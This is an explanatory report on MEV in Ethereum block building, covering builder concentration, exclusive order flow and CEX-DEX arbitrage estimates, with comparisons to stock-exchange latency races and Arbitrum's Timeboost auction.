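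B can win blocks by bidding more than they are worth to it. To take the block in the example from A, it would have to bid just over 0.15 ETH for a block worth 0.10 ETH to it, a loss of about 0.05 ETH. Winning a fifth of a day's 7,200 slots at that loss would cost it about 72 ETH a day. New builders can spend less by choosing blocks in which the leader has little exclusive value. Quasar, a recent entrant, targets blocks that yield no profit and wins about 70% of them, according to Rosenmayr and Samadi. When it subsidizes a block, it pays only a few dollars on average.

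The data fit this account. Öz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between market share and profit margin among the ten largest builders. Builders with at least one exclusive provider of orders made a profit on 46% of their blocks, compared with 20% for the others. These correlations don't show whether exclusive orders or success came first, but the timing of one deal suggests that the orders did. In February 2024, the Telegram trading bot Banana Gun began sending orders apparently only to Titan, and Titan's market share and profits began to surge that month.

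The share of a block's value that counts as exclusive depends on the definition. Öz and colleagues found that transactions absent from the public mempool supplied 67% of block value while using 20% of the gas. But some of those transactions may have gone privately to several builders, and builders who have the same order will bid away the profit from it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, came closer to measuring exclusivity. They grouped transactions by the program they addressed and compared where each group's payments went with the builders' overall market shares. Their measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its standard form is

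D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of a group's payments that went to builder i, and qᵢ is that builder's share of the market. If the payments simply follow market shares, D is zero. If they all go to a builder with half the market, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and if they all go to a builder with 5%, it is ln 20, or about 3. The comparison keeps a large builder's ordinary share of everyone's transactions from looking like a special relationship. Zhang and colleagues also weighted D by the total paid, so that a few transactions that happened to land with one builder would count for little.

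Of 164,249 groups between September 2023 and August 2025, 75 were classified as exclusive, and these supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. Large builders also had other income, while small builders tended either to depend entirely on exclusive orders or to receive none.

### Fewer builders, and a larger share for them

Flashbots, builder0x69 and beaverbuild together made more than half of all blocks from November 2022 to March 2023. In Öz and colleagues' data, from October 2023 to March 2024, beaverbuild made 35% of auctioned blocks, while rsync and Titan made 23% each. By September 2024, Titan and beaverbuild had a combined share of 87.7%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues, cited by Mancino and Sevim, similarly found that two builders made more than 85% of blocks. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on Flashbots' research forum, later put Titan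 and beaverbuild's share at about 95% of auctioned blocks and noted their faster bidding.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which equals 1 when one firm has the whole market. Heimbach and colleagues found a fairly stable value of about 0.17 for block builders from November 2022. For January 2024 to April 2025, *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) reports 0.32 when converted to the same scale, about 2.5 times the concentration among Ethereum's former miners.

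Rated's *PBS Landscape*, an online dashboard, gives a more recent but undated snapshot of roughly 7,000 blocks, about a day's worth. Titan built 51% of them, BuilderNet 30% and Quasar 16%. The index for these shares is about 0.37 if BuilderNet counts as one builder, or nearer 0.31 if its three operators are counted separately and assumed to have equal shares.

| Source | Period | Largest builders' share of blocks | Builders' share of the value |
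|---|---|---|---|
| Heimbach and colleagues | September 2022 to March 2023 | three made over half | under 10% |
| Öz and colleagues | October 2023 to March 2024 | three made about 80% | 11% (ten largest builders) |
| *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* | January 2024 to April 2025 | three made 86% | – |
| Rosenmayr and Samadi | January 2024 to August 2026 | Titan made about half at the end | 23% |
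| Rated | undated snapshot | three made 96% | – |

The last column shows the builders' share of the total that builders and proposers received. Rosenmayr and Samadi count $404 million for builders and $1.36 billion for proposers. The builders' figures may overstate what they keep, because they may later refund part of it to the senders of orders. But the figures also leave out what beaverbuild and rsync earned for the trading firms that ran them. The studies use somewhat different methods, but the increase in the builders' share is large enough that proposers have probably lost some of theirs.

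Titan builds half of the blocks, but by August 2026 it took 80–85% of what builders kept, before refunds. On average it kept more than 80 cents for every dollar it paid proposers, or about 44% of the combined amount, up from 30 cents per dollar in mid-2025. Most other builders kept about 20 cents. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that five of the seven largest payers of priority fees had exclusive arrangements with a builder, four of them with Titan.

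For part of this period, the auction price overstated the value of a block instead of understating it. Around September 2025, builders subsidised 70–82% of blocks, first because Quasar tried to enter the market and then because BuilderNet and Titan responded. In those months, the payment to the proposer often exceeded the fees and direct payments the winning builder collected. The subsidies had mostly ended by early 2026, and in the months before August builders made a profit on more than 80% of blocks.

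### Does concentration cost anyone?

Rosenmayr and Samadi, whose firm Greenfield has invested in Titan's parent company, argue that a builder's surplus reflects its advantage over the next-best builder. They say builders increasingly refund this surplus to the senders of orders instead of taking it from validators. They also argue that exclusive deals provide services the auction lacks, such as secrecy for a trading strategy, exact placement within a block, or a promise to include a transaction only under certain conditions.

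A's 0.05 ETH came at the proposer's expense if, without the deal, the bot would have sent its orders to every builder. If the bot trusted only A and would otherwise have sent no orders, the proposer lost nothing. The blocks can't show which is true. *Boost+* cites earlier studies that link exclusive orders to lower proposer profits, and the builders' growing share suggests the same link, but neither shows how much of the value would have existed under open access.

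The effect on users is also unclear, because a refund goes to whoever controls the orders, often a bot or wallet provider, which may not pass it on.

Zhang and colleagues blame the design of the market. Competition normally needs diminishing returns to scale, equally informed rivals and low barriers to entry, and they argue that separating builders from proposers violates all three. They also found that Titan's and beaverbuild's market shares closely followed their exclusive revenue while the builders were establishing their lead, but not afterwards. They conclude that the leaders no longer depended on a steady income from exclusive orders.

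Beaverbuild's experience suggests that even a leading builder can't do without those orders for long. It was level with Titan at about 40% in 2025, when it announced that it would retire its own builder and join BuilderNet. Maestro, another Telegram trading bot, followed it at first but has preferred Titan since about February 2026. The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway, which had worked exclusively with beaverbuild, now sends its transactions to all the large builders. Beaverbuild changed its technology at the same time, so its customers may have left because the service got worse. Whatever their reason, large customers can hurt a builder by leaving, but much of beaverbuild's business went to Titan, the other leader.

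Censorship is a separate concern. The Ethereum Foundation web page discussed by Heimbach and colleagues suggests that concentrated building does no harm as long as validators remain decentralised. If the three largest builders in Rated's snapshot all refused a transaction, about one auctioned block in 25 could still include it, so the wait would average about five minutes. Blocks that validators build themselves would shorten the wait somewhat. That delay is tolerable for an ordinary transfer but could be expensive for a borrower trying to add collateral before a liquidation.

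### Sharing orders among builders

Flashbots created BuilderNet to stop orders from being tied to a single builder. Its operators share the orders they receive and run their software in secure hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner. Blockworks' *Flashbots’ BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* describes the aim as returning more of the extracted value and fees to users, on the view that users create that value.

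BuilderNet has gained a substantial share of blocks but much less of the profit. *Boost+* put its share of blocks at about 25% in February 2026 and noted that BuilderNet has no formal mechanism to reward operators for better building methods. Rosenmayr and Samadi say that operators must run Flashbots' standard software without their own improvements, and that the secure hardware may slow them down.

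A slow builder can lose money by winning an auction. If prices change and a block loses value just before the deadline, a fast builder lowers its bid, while a slow one may win at the old price. This could explain why Flashbots' own BuilderNet operator often lost more than $100 on each block it subsidised. But the other two operators spent far less with similar hardware, so the difference may have more to do with Flashbots' bidding strategy.

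Öz and colleagues list other possible remedies. Sealed bids would stop A from seeing how little it needs to bid to beat B, so it might bid more than 0.10 ETH to be safe. Encrypted transactions would hide users' trades from builders until execution, so users would have less reason to trust a particular builder. Inclusion lists would require blocks to contain certain transactions, which helps against censorship but would barely change the profits from exclusive orders.

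### Moving the auction into the protocol

The remedy closest to adoption is EIP-7732, a planned change that would move the auction into Ethereum's protocol. Proposers would no longer have to trust relays to deliver the promised payment. Heimbach and colleagues found that proposers had received 98.7% of what relays promised, and that two relays accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. One of them, Eden, announced a block worth 278.29 ETH that paid its proposer 0.16 ETH. The other, Manifold, was not checking payments, and on 15 October 2022 a builder exploited this by submitting blocks with false bids. Proposers published 184 of them and received nothing, while the builder kept the profit.

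A guaranteed payment would not make relays or builders keep their other promises. bloXroute, for example, advertised that one of its relays filtered out front-running, but the relay let through 2,002 sandwich attacks. In *SoK: Current State of Ethereum's Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation*, Koegler (2025) expects that an auction inside the protocol could lower validators' operating costs, but reports fears that participants might collude or that the chain might stall.

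The change would also leave builders free to make exclusive deals. In the example, the proposer could be more certain of receiving its 0.10 ETH, but B's block would still be worth only 0.10 ETH, so A would have no reason to pay more.

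## Arbitrage between centralised exchanges and on-chain markets

The trading firms behind two of Ethereum's large builders, beaverbuild and rsync, were also the biggest players in arbitrage that exploits price differences between a centralised exchange (CEX) such as Binance and an on-chain, or decentralised, exchange (DEX) such as Uniswap. Anyone can see what a searcher paid on the DEX, but its earnings on the CEX are private, so researchers have to estimate the profit.

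### One trade in two places

Take the pool from the earlier examples, which holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and quotes 2,000 USDC per ETH. Ignoring all fees, a trade goes like this:

1. The price of ETH on Binance jumps from 2,000 to 2,020. The pool still quotes 2,000, because its price changes only when somebody trades with it, and no trade can take effect before the next block.
2. A searcher privately sends builders an order to buy ETH from the pool, with a payment for a place near the top of the block.
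3. The order goes through in the next block. The searcher gets 4.96 ETH for 9,975 USDC, an average of 2,010 each, and the pool's price rises to 2,020.
4. The searcher sells the 4.96 ETH on Binance at 2,020 and receives 10,025 USDC, for a profit of about 50 USDC. Traders call this sale the hedge, because it protects the searcher against a fall in the price of ETH.

A trade's position in the block matters because the first searcher to buy gets the old price and leaves nothing for the next. *Second Thoughts* (2026) cites a study of 157,000 such trades, nearly all of which were at the top of their blocks.

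Unlike a purely on-chain arbitrage, an arbitrage between a centralised exchange (CEX) and an on-chain market can't execute both trades in a single transaction. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, assume that searchers hedge only after the on-chain purchase has gone through, so the price can move against them before they hedge. *Second Thoughts* describes traders who act in both markets at once, which locks in the CEX price, but their on-chain order may not be included in the block.

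The trade also requires capital. In a pool 25 times as large, the same price gap would be worth about 1,240 USDC, but the searcher would need about 250,000 USDC to buy the ETH.

*Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib, 2024) follows the bidding for one block on 16 October 2023. In less than ten seconds, the price of ETH on Binance moved by more than 0.6% and the price of bitcoin by more than 1.3%. Builders' bids started to climb shortly afterwards, and beaverbuild and rsync bid far more than everyone else.

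### What the pool loses

The searcher's profit comes from liquidity providers, the people who deposit a pool's assets in return for trading fees. In the example, their pool sold 4.96 ETH at an average of 2,010 when the market price was 2,020.

Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, measure this loss by comparing the pool with an imaginary trader who always holds the same amount of ETH as the pool but makes every trade at the CEX price. The gap is the loss-versus-rebalancing, and in their model it equals the arbitrageurs' profit. The comparison strips out the gains and losses from simply owning ETH, which accounted for 99.991% of the variation in returns in the Uniswap pool they studied.

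When the price rises by a small amount dP and the pool sells dx of ETH, the average selling price is halfway between the old and new prices. The arbitrageur therefore makes

profit = ½ × dx × dP.

A bigger price change raises both the profit on each ETH and the number of ETH traded, so the profit grows with the square of the change. Adding up the squared percentage changes over a day gives the day's variance, σ², where σ is the daily volatility. For a constant-product pool,

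daily loss = pool value × σ² ÷ 8.

The 8 comes from multiplying three factors of ½. The first is the ½ in the profit formula. The second arises because the pool sells about half a percent of its ETH when the price rises by 1%, and the third because ETH makes up half of the pool's value.

With a volatility of 5% a day, the loss is 0.0025 ÷ 8, or about 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A pool worth $100 million would lose $31,250 a day. If volatility doubled, the pool would lose $125,000 a day.

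The formula rests on strong assumptions: the CEX can absorb a trade of any size without moving its price, and that price never jumps. Arbitrageurs can trade with the pool at any moment, rather than once per block, and pay no fees to either exchange or to the blockchain. Liquidity providers never add or withdraw assets. The formula covers only price gaps that start with a move on the CEX, so it leaves out the profit from back-running a large trade on the DEX.

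Losses in other kinds of pool can exceed 3.1 basis points. The third version of Uniswap lets providers restrict their deposits to a narrow price range, which can make the loss per dollar much larger.

Ordinary traders pay providers fees, which may exceed the providers' losses to arbitrage. In the Uniswap pool, from August 2021 to July 2022, fees exceeded loss-versus-rebalancing by about 8% of the pool's value.

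### Why small gaps are worth almost nothing

Fees change the arbitrageur's calculation a great deal. Heimbach and colleagues derive the profit on a constant-product pool when the DEX charges a fee f and the CEX charges g:

profit = L × (√((1 − f)(1 − g) × P_off) − √P_on)² ÷ ((1 − f) × √P_on).

P_on is the pool's price, P_off is the higher price on the CEX, and L is the square root of the product of the pool's holdings. With illustrative fees of 0.3% on the DEX and 0.1% on the CEX, a price gap smaller than about 0.4% yields no profit. The next table applies the formula to the example pool. Its last column uses a CEX fee of 0.01725%, the lowest that Binance offered its largest customers.

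| Price gap | Profit without fees (USDC) | CEX fee of 0.1% (USDC) | CEX fee of 0.01725% (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.47 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 17.78 | 23.09 |
| 5% | 1,220 | 1,029 | 1,068 |

Two searchers with the same place in the same block can therefore earn different amounts. On a 0.5% price gap, the one with lower CEX fees makes more than three times as much and can outbid the other for the place.

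The table also shows how much profit depends on occasional large moves. A hundred gaps of 0.5% add as much to the variance as a single gap of 5%, and without fees they would yield about the same profit. With a CEX fee of 0.1%, the hundred small gaps bring in 48 USDC, compared with 1,029 USDC for the large one.

### Estimating the unseen hedge

Heimbach and colleagues looked for trades on Ethereum whose other half seemed to have taken place elsewhere. They identified trades worth $132 billion between September 2022 and October 2023, more than a quarter of all trading volume on Ethereum's five largest DEXs. Eleven searchers accounted for over 80% of the $132 billion, and two for nearly half. These figures measure trading volume, not profit.

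To estimate earnings, Wu and colleagues collected private transactions that contained a block's first trade in a given direction in some pool. They removed sandwiches, liquidations, purely on-chain arbitrage and trades by services with retail customers, and kept only pairs of tokens listed on a major CEX. That left 8.7 million transactions between 8 August 2023 and 8 March 2025.

They then valued each trade at Binance's prices, at half-second intervals from one second before the slot began to ten seconds after. For a searcher that used y units of token B to buy x units of token A,

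revenue at time t = x × price of A at t − y × price of B at t − CEX fees.

Suppose a searcher buys 10 ETH for 20,000 USDC. ETH trades on Binance at 2,010 half a second into the slot, at 2,012 after one second and at 2,008 after two. Before fees, the trade brings in 100, 120 or 80 USDC, depending on when the searcher hedges.

Wu and colleagues reasoned that a searcher's own selling pushes the price down, so its return should peak just before it starts to hedge. For each searcher, they found the time at which the median return across its trades was highest, and valued all of that searcher's trades at that time. The peak came half a second into the slot for SCP, the firm behind beaverbuild, and after 1.5 seconds for Wintermute, the firm behind rsync. Four of the 23 largest searchers showed no clear peak, perhaps because they held their tokens for longer. Wu and colleagues left out these four,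 which made 2.7% of the trades.

Picking the best moment tends to overstate revenue. So does using the midpoint between the CEX's buying and selling prices, because a searcher who hedges pays part of that spread and also moves the price. Wu and colleagues therefore call their estimates for individual searchers upper bounds. Their rules also miss some arbitrage, such as trades in tokens that Binance does not list, so the total could be too high or too low. Mancino and Sevim's *SoK* includes this total among figures it describes as lower bounds, but Wu and colleagues' method does not support that description.

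### Seven million trades

The remaining 19 searchers made 7,203,560 trades totalling $241.7 billion and earned an estimated $233.8 million before paying builders. That is about 97 cents for every $1,000 traded, or $32 per trade. The three largest searchers had median earnings of only $6 to $11 per trade, so large trades pulled the average up, as they do for block payments.

There were about 5,000 to 6,000 trades per day in the third quarter of 2023 and 7.2 times as many in the first quarter of 2025. These counts include the roughly 15% of trades that Wu and colleagues later excluded. By early 2025, 11 of the original 23 searchers were still active. Wintermute, SCP and a searcher that the researchers nicknamed Kayle took 73% of the value over the full 19 months and about 90% in early 2025.

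| Searcher | Volume ($ billion) | Revenue ($ million) | Paid to builders ($ million) | Kept ($ million) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | 74.8 | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 34% |
| SCP | 63.5 | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | 19% |
| Kayle | 41.0 | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 43% |
| Shen | 12.3 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 65% |
| Maokai | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 75% |

Shen and Maokai are also nicknames. Shen kept almost as much as SCP on less than a fifth of the volume. Maokai earned about $7.50 per $1,000 traded, nearly eight times Wintermute's rate, mainly by trading less popular tokens.

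Large firms can't simply move their capital into obscure tokens. Searchers who specialised in them usually traded less than $5,000 at a time, because a bigger order would have moved the price against them. In the most popular tokens, searchers often traded more than $10,000 at a time and earned a much thinner margin. Extra capital is therefore worth much more to a searcher trading ETH against dollar tokens than to one trading obscure tokens.

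One searcher, nicknamed Graves, sent nearly all its trades to the builder Titan and paid builders $353,000, about twice its estimated revenue. A trader has no reason to keep paying more than it earns, so Graves may have received refunds off-chain or had income that the method missed. Its profit is therefore hard to estimate from its on-chain payments.

### When the searcher owns the builder

SCP's payments to builders are hard to interpret for another reason. Suppose an arbitrage brings in $100, the searcher pays its own builder $90, and the builder pays the proposer $60. The searcher appears to keep only $10, but the firm that owns both keeps $40, because only the $60 leaves the firm. If the searcher paid its builder $70 instead, the firm would still keep $40, unless the builder also changed its bid.

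SCP and Wintermute paid nearly 90% of their arbitrage revenue to their own builders in blocks those builders produced. Wu and colleagues therefore added each builder's profit to what its searcher kept from trades in that builder's blocks.

| Builder and searcher | Builder's profit ($ million) | Kept by the searcher ($ million) | Combined ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beaverbuild and SCP | 66.7 | 11.1 | 77.7 |
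| rsync and Wintermute | 9.7 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Titan, no searcher of its own | 92.4 | – | 92.4 |

Beaverbuild was almost seven times as profitable as rsync when only the builders' accounts are counted, but just over three times as profitable when the searchers are included. The combined figures include both arbitrage income and the builders' profits from other customers' orders. Titan may have refunded part of its profit to the traders who supplied those orders.

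Counting the searchers' profits reduced the number of loss-making blocks by only about 15%, so those profits do not explain most of the blocks that beaverbuild and rsync subsidised.

A firm may also pay its builder to help the builder win market share. Titan and beaverbuild were gaining ground in early 2024, and Wintermute's median margin shrank to less than 10% by June as it passed more of its revenue to rsync. That month Kayle, which worked closely with Titan, began to grow quickly. From June to September, the share of arbitrage volume that Kayle landed in Titan's blocks and Titan's share of all blocks rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.74. When either increased, the other tended to increase the next day.

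By September, rsync's share had fallen below 5%, and Wintermute's margin had recovered. Wu and colleagues infer that Wintermute had stopped sacrificing trading profit to support rsync. If they are right, some of the $47.1 million Wintermute paid builders was spent to keep rsync competitive, and the rest better reflects what its places in those blocks were worth.

### One pool in September 2025

Wu and colleagues' data end in March 2025. In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) used data from 13 to 29 September 2025 to investigate why models of CEX-DEX arbitrage predicted so little profit when searchers were evidently making a lot. They examined a single Uniswap pool of ETH and USDT, a dollar token, which held about $86 million.

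| Method | Arbitrage volume per day | Value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-versus-rebalancing formula without fees, at 2.1% daily volatility | – | $4,740 |
| Earlier model with fees and no price jumps | $0.39 million | $48 |
| Model with fees and price jumps | $3.72 million | $1,454 |
| Observed | $1.97 million | $2,030 |

The first row applies the formula to the pool's size and the researchers' volatility estimate. In the last row, the volume covers only trades that the usual detection rules flagged, but the value is an estimate of payments to block builders from all of the pool's trades.

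Fees account for the drop from $4,740 to $48. If the price moves only in small steps, arbitrageurs correct each gap as soon as it slightly exceeds the fees, so they rarely find a large one. But real prices sometimes jump. On 9 December 2024, ETH rose 2.8% on Binance within one second, from $3,542 to $3,640. Allowing for jumps raised the predicted profit 30-fold and brought it much closer to the observed payments.

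The $1,454 is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on an assumed difference between buying and selling prices on the CEX. The fitted jumps are also hard to interpret. They have an average size of −24.9% and a 4.5% chance of occurring in any given second, so they can't be literal changes in the price of ETH. But the basic argument does not depend on these numbers, since it follows from the effect of fees on small price gaps between the CEX and the on-chain market.

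A simpler check supports the view that detection rules miss much of the arbitrage. The pool handled about $6.4 million of trades per day, and the rules flagged 31% of that as arbitrage. Ladóczki and colleagues compared the pool's price with CEX prices just before each trade and found that volume was concentrated in trades where the gap roughly equalled or exceeded the fee. This suggests that arbitrage made up about half of the volume.

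*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) studies another network, one that auctions faster access. It values trades by Wintermute and another firm, Selini, using CEX prices, as Wu and colleagues did. Most of its analysis includes only trades with a positive estimated profit, so it measures successful arbitrage rather than what the firms earned after losses.

### Arbitrage across blockchains

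The other half of a trade can also take place on a second blockchain. Suppose two pools, each the size of the example pool, quote 2,000 USDC per ETH on one chain and 2,020 on another. If every other market on each chain has the same price as the local pool, only someone who can trade on both chains can profit. They can buy ETH at the lower price and sell it at the higher one until the prices meet, making about 25 USDC before fees.

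Mancino and Sevim's *SoK* extends the definition of MEV to cover such cases. The maximum is taken over the orderings on all the chains together, and the profit is the sum of what a party makes on each. This joint maximum can exceed the sum of the separate maxima, which are both zero in the example. The definition treats a CEX as another market whose own operator controls the order of trades. A party that controlled the order on several markets could also ensure that both halves of its trade went through.

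The same survey reports that Öz, Ferreira Torres and colleagues identified 242,535 cross-chain arbitrages that made a total profit of $8.65 million, or about $36 each. That is far less than the $90 million that Wu's 19 searchers kept after paying builders, but the two studies cover different markets and use different methods. The categories can also overlap, because a cross-chain arbitrage and a CEX-DEX arbitrage may look identical in Ethereum data alone. Wu and colleagues found no known cross-chain traders in their data but could not rule out others.

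### Paying for a place, and paying for a correct price

CEX-DEX arbitrage is useful to other traders. After the searcher in the example buys its 4.96 ETH, the pool's price matches the market price again, so the next person to sell ETH there gets a fair price. Part of the profit could therefore be seen as a reward for keeping prices accurate.

The searcher, however, read ETH's price of 2,020 on Binance rather than discovering it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) treats the CEX price as already set when a trade reaches any one pool. It cites a finding by Makarov and Schoar that buying and selling pressure shared by 34 exchanges explains 80% of bitcoin's returns. Milionis and colleagues similarly attribute the pool's losses to traders who know the current market price, rather than to traders who can predict the next one.

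Somebody has to trade with the pool to bring its price up to date, but it rarely has to be a particular searcher. If a runner-up would have made the same trade in the same block, the winner improves the price very little. To keep prices accurate, the reward need only cover the costs and risks of the searchers who do the work. A searcher can earn more than that if it has faster connections, cheaper access to a CEX or a better chance of getting its trade into the block.

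Payments to builders roughly measure what a place in the block is worth, as long as the searcher and builder are separate firms. In Wu and colleagues' data, the 13 searchers without a preferred builder had revenue of about $59 million and paid builders 37% of it. The six that sent most of their volume to one builder had revenue of $175 million and paid 70%.

Ties to builders only partly explain this difference. Among the independent searchers, the share paid to builders ranged from 17% to 74%. A searcher nicknamed Ahri paid the highest share, and it traded only the most popular tokens, where competition is probably fiercest. Ladóczki and colleagues suspect that competition for such trades is now strong enough for builders to collect most of the profit. Searchers would then keep little more than enough to cover the cost of correcting prices, and most of the profit would be position value.

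The value of the position also depends on who holds it. A home validator with no CEX account can't make the trade, so its slot is worth whatever a builder will pay for it. A trading firm that already makes these trades as an ordinary searcher and pays builders 37% of the revenue would save that 37% by controlling the block. It would also win trades it now loses to rivals. A firm with lower fees or more capital would gain more from the same block. A bond based on past payments to proposers could be large enough for the home validator but much too small for the trading firm, whose profit appears only in its CEX account.

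## What a head start is worth: stock-exchange races and blockchain time advantages

A searcher that buys ETH from a pool before the pool's price catches up with Binance only has to act slightly sooner than its rivals. Stock traders run the same kind of race at much higher speeds. An Ethereum proposer can also profit by waiting a little before it chooses a block. Since 2025, the Arbitrum network has auctioned a head start of a fifth of a second, with each auction covering one minute.

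### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Suppose a trading firm is offering shares at £10.00 when a jump in a related futures contract makes them worth £10.02. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and several other firms send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange processes messages one at a time. If a buyer's order is processed before the cancellation, the buyer gains two pence a share at the first firm's expense. This is called latency arbitrage, in which everyone sees the public information and the fastest trader profits.

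Ordinary market data show only the winner's trade in a race, because the losers' messages change nothing on the exchange. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete record of messages for the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. This record includes orders that arrived too late to buy anything and cancellations that arrived too late to prevent a trade.

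The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to be so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The researchers set that limit by adding the exchange's processing time, typically 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the 29 microseconds that the fastest traders needed to respond, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

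The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only about four pairs a day would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems changed the order. Races took up about 0.0001% of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

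The average race was worth about £2, judged by the stock's price ten seconds later. The median was zero, and one race in a hundred was worth more than £45. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses.

The profit in these races depends on who arrives first, not on the size of the lead, so a price per second is meaningless. Dividing £2 by a lead of 5 to 10 microseconds would value a second at £200,000 or more, but a lead of a full second would have won the same £2.

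Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or £42 per £1 million. Firms that post offers recover the money they lose in races by charging everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together, so a lead of a few microseconds would no longer matter.

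"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that race profits are about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. At 0.42 basis points of trading volume, $5 billion corresponds to about $120 trillion of trading. The extrapolation assumes a steady relationship between race profits and trading volume. Volume explained 81% of the daily variation in race profits in London, but the ratio may differ in countries with different fees, price steps and numbers of exchanges. Changing the time window that defines a race gives global estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, but this range does not account for the possibility that London is atypical.

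The fast firms also keep less than the prize, because they spend heavily on microwave links, specialised hardware and sites next to exchanges to win it.

### Waiting for a higher bid

An Ethereum proposer has no rival during its slot, so it can gain by waiting. The MEV-Boost auction effectively ends when the proposer requests the best bid from the relays. Bids tend to rise until then, because builders receive more orders and prices on centralised exchanges keep moving.

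Natale and Moser (2024), in *The cost of artificial latency in the PBS context*, estimated how much a block proposer gains by deliberately waiting. They work for Chorus One, a company that runs validators for clients and had been testing such delays on Ethereum. The median winning bid became available about 0.24 seconds into the slot. In 1,000 simulations, they calculated how much more a proposer would have received by waiting until 0.95 seconds. The median gain was 1.28%, but the gain was 24% or more for one block in 20. Over many blocks, the average gain was about 5% of MEV income, enough to raise a validator's total annual return from 4.2% to 4.27%.

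The average payment is about 0.12 ETH, so a 5% gain from waiting roughly 0.7 seconds is worth 0.006 ETH, or about 0.008 ETH per second. Another estimate is about 0.0065 ETH per second, which is close given how rough the calculation is. A 5% gain is plausible because waiting 0.7 seconds gives a proposer about 6% more time to collect value than the usual 12 seconds.

Those 0.7 seconds come from the next proposer, which has less time unless it also waits. If every proposer waited equally long, each would again have 12 seconds and none would gain. Delayed blocks also tend to be fuller, which raises the base fee in the next block. Ethereum destroys this fee instead of paying it to the proposer. In an example from Natale and Moser, a 0.5% rise in destroyed fees cuts the next proposer's payment from 0.077 to 0.074 ETH.

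A proposer that waits too long can lose its block. A committee of validators votes in each slot, and if the block reaches them late, the network may leave it out of the ledger. The proposer then loses about 0.12 ETH from the auction and 0.034 ETH from the protocol, while a successful delay gains it 0.006 ETH. On those averages, waiting is profitable only if it raises the risk of losing the block by less than about four percentage points.

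Moderate delays seem to be safer than that. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* reports that late blocks often survived and that discarded blocks were not consistently later than the others. In its simulations, only long delays disrupted agreement on the ledger. Natale and Moser chose a limit of 0.95 seconds, which they believed to be safe, and say that the limit needs further research.

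### Arbitrum's fast lane

Arbitrum processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and settles the results there. A single operator, the sequencer, normally executes transactions in order of arrival, and there is no public mempool. On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a head start as follows:

1. During the first 45 seconds of each minute, traders submit sealed bids for the next minute.
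2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A lone bidder pays a reserve price, initially 0.001 ETH.
3. During the winner's minute, the sequencer executes its transactions on arrival and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

The winner can't see, exclude or rearrange other people's transactions. Its whole privilege is the head start.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025, since updated with data to April 2026) covers 494,608 of these auctions. Arbitrum collected 2,443 ETH from them, or about $7.1 million, which is $14 a minute. The trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital won 77% of the auctions. Adding Kairos, a service that resells access, brings the combined share to 99.74%. The median auction had two bids.

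Of the 48.5 million transactions sent through the fast lane, 30% failed. Failing cost little, since Wintermute's transactions averaged about two cents each in fees in August 2025. Even with the head start, a trader can't see which regular transactions are about to reach the pool, so the price it wants may be gone. Kairos had a higher failure rate, 41%, partly because it sometimes forwarded several customers' attempts at the same opportunity. In one block, four of its six transactions failed, although each would have succeeded on its own.

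Timeboost's designers had hoped to reduce such wasted attempts, but the share of transactions that failed across the whole network fell only slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost mostly moved the waste into the fast lane. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) looks for bursts of near-identical transactions instead and reports more favourable findings, which *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* cites as evidence that spam decreased. Both conclusions could be right if wasted attempts fell overall but more of them used the fast lane.

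### What the winners earned

Nearly all the profit came from arbitrage between centralised exchanges and Arbitrum's on-chain markets. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) estimated this profit in *TimeBoost* by valuing each fast-lane trade at Binance's prices five seconds later. Whether the winners made money depends on how one treats trades with an estimated loss.

| Period and firm | Paid for the lane ($ thousand) | Profit, all trades ($ thousand) | Profit, winning trades only ($ thousand) |
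|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Wintermute | 342 | 578 | 1,275 |
| August 2025, Selini | 237 | 496 | 865 |
| June to August 2025, Wintermute | 1,138 | 863 | 2,152 |
| June to August 2025, Selini | 1,087 | 1,074 | 2,070 |

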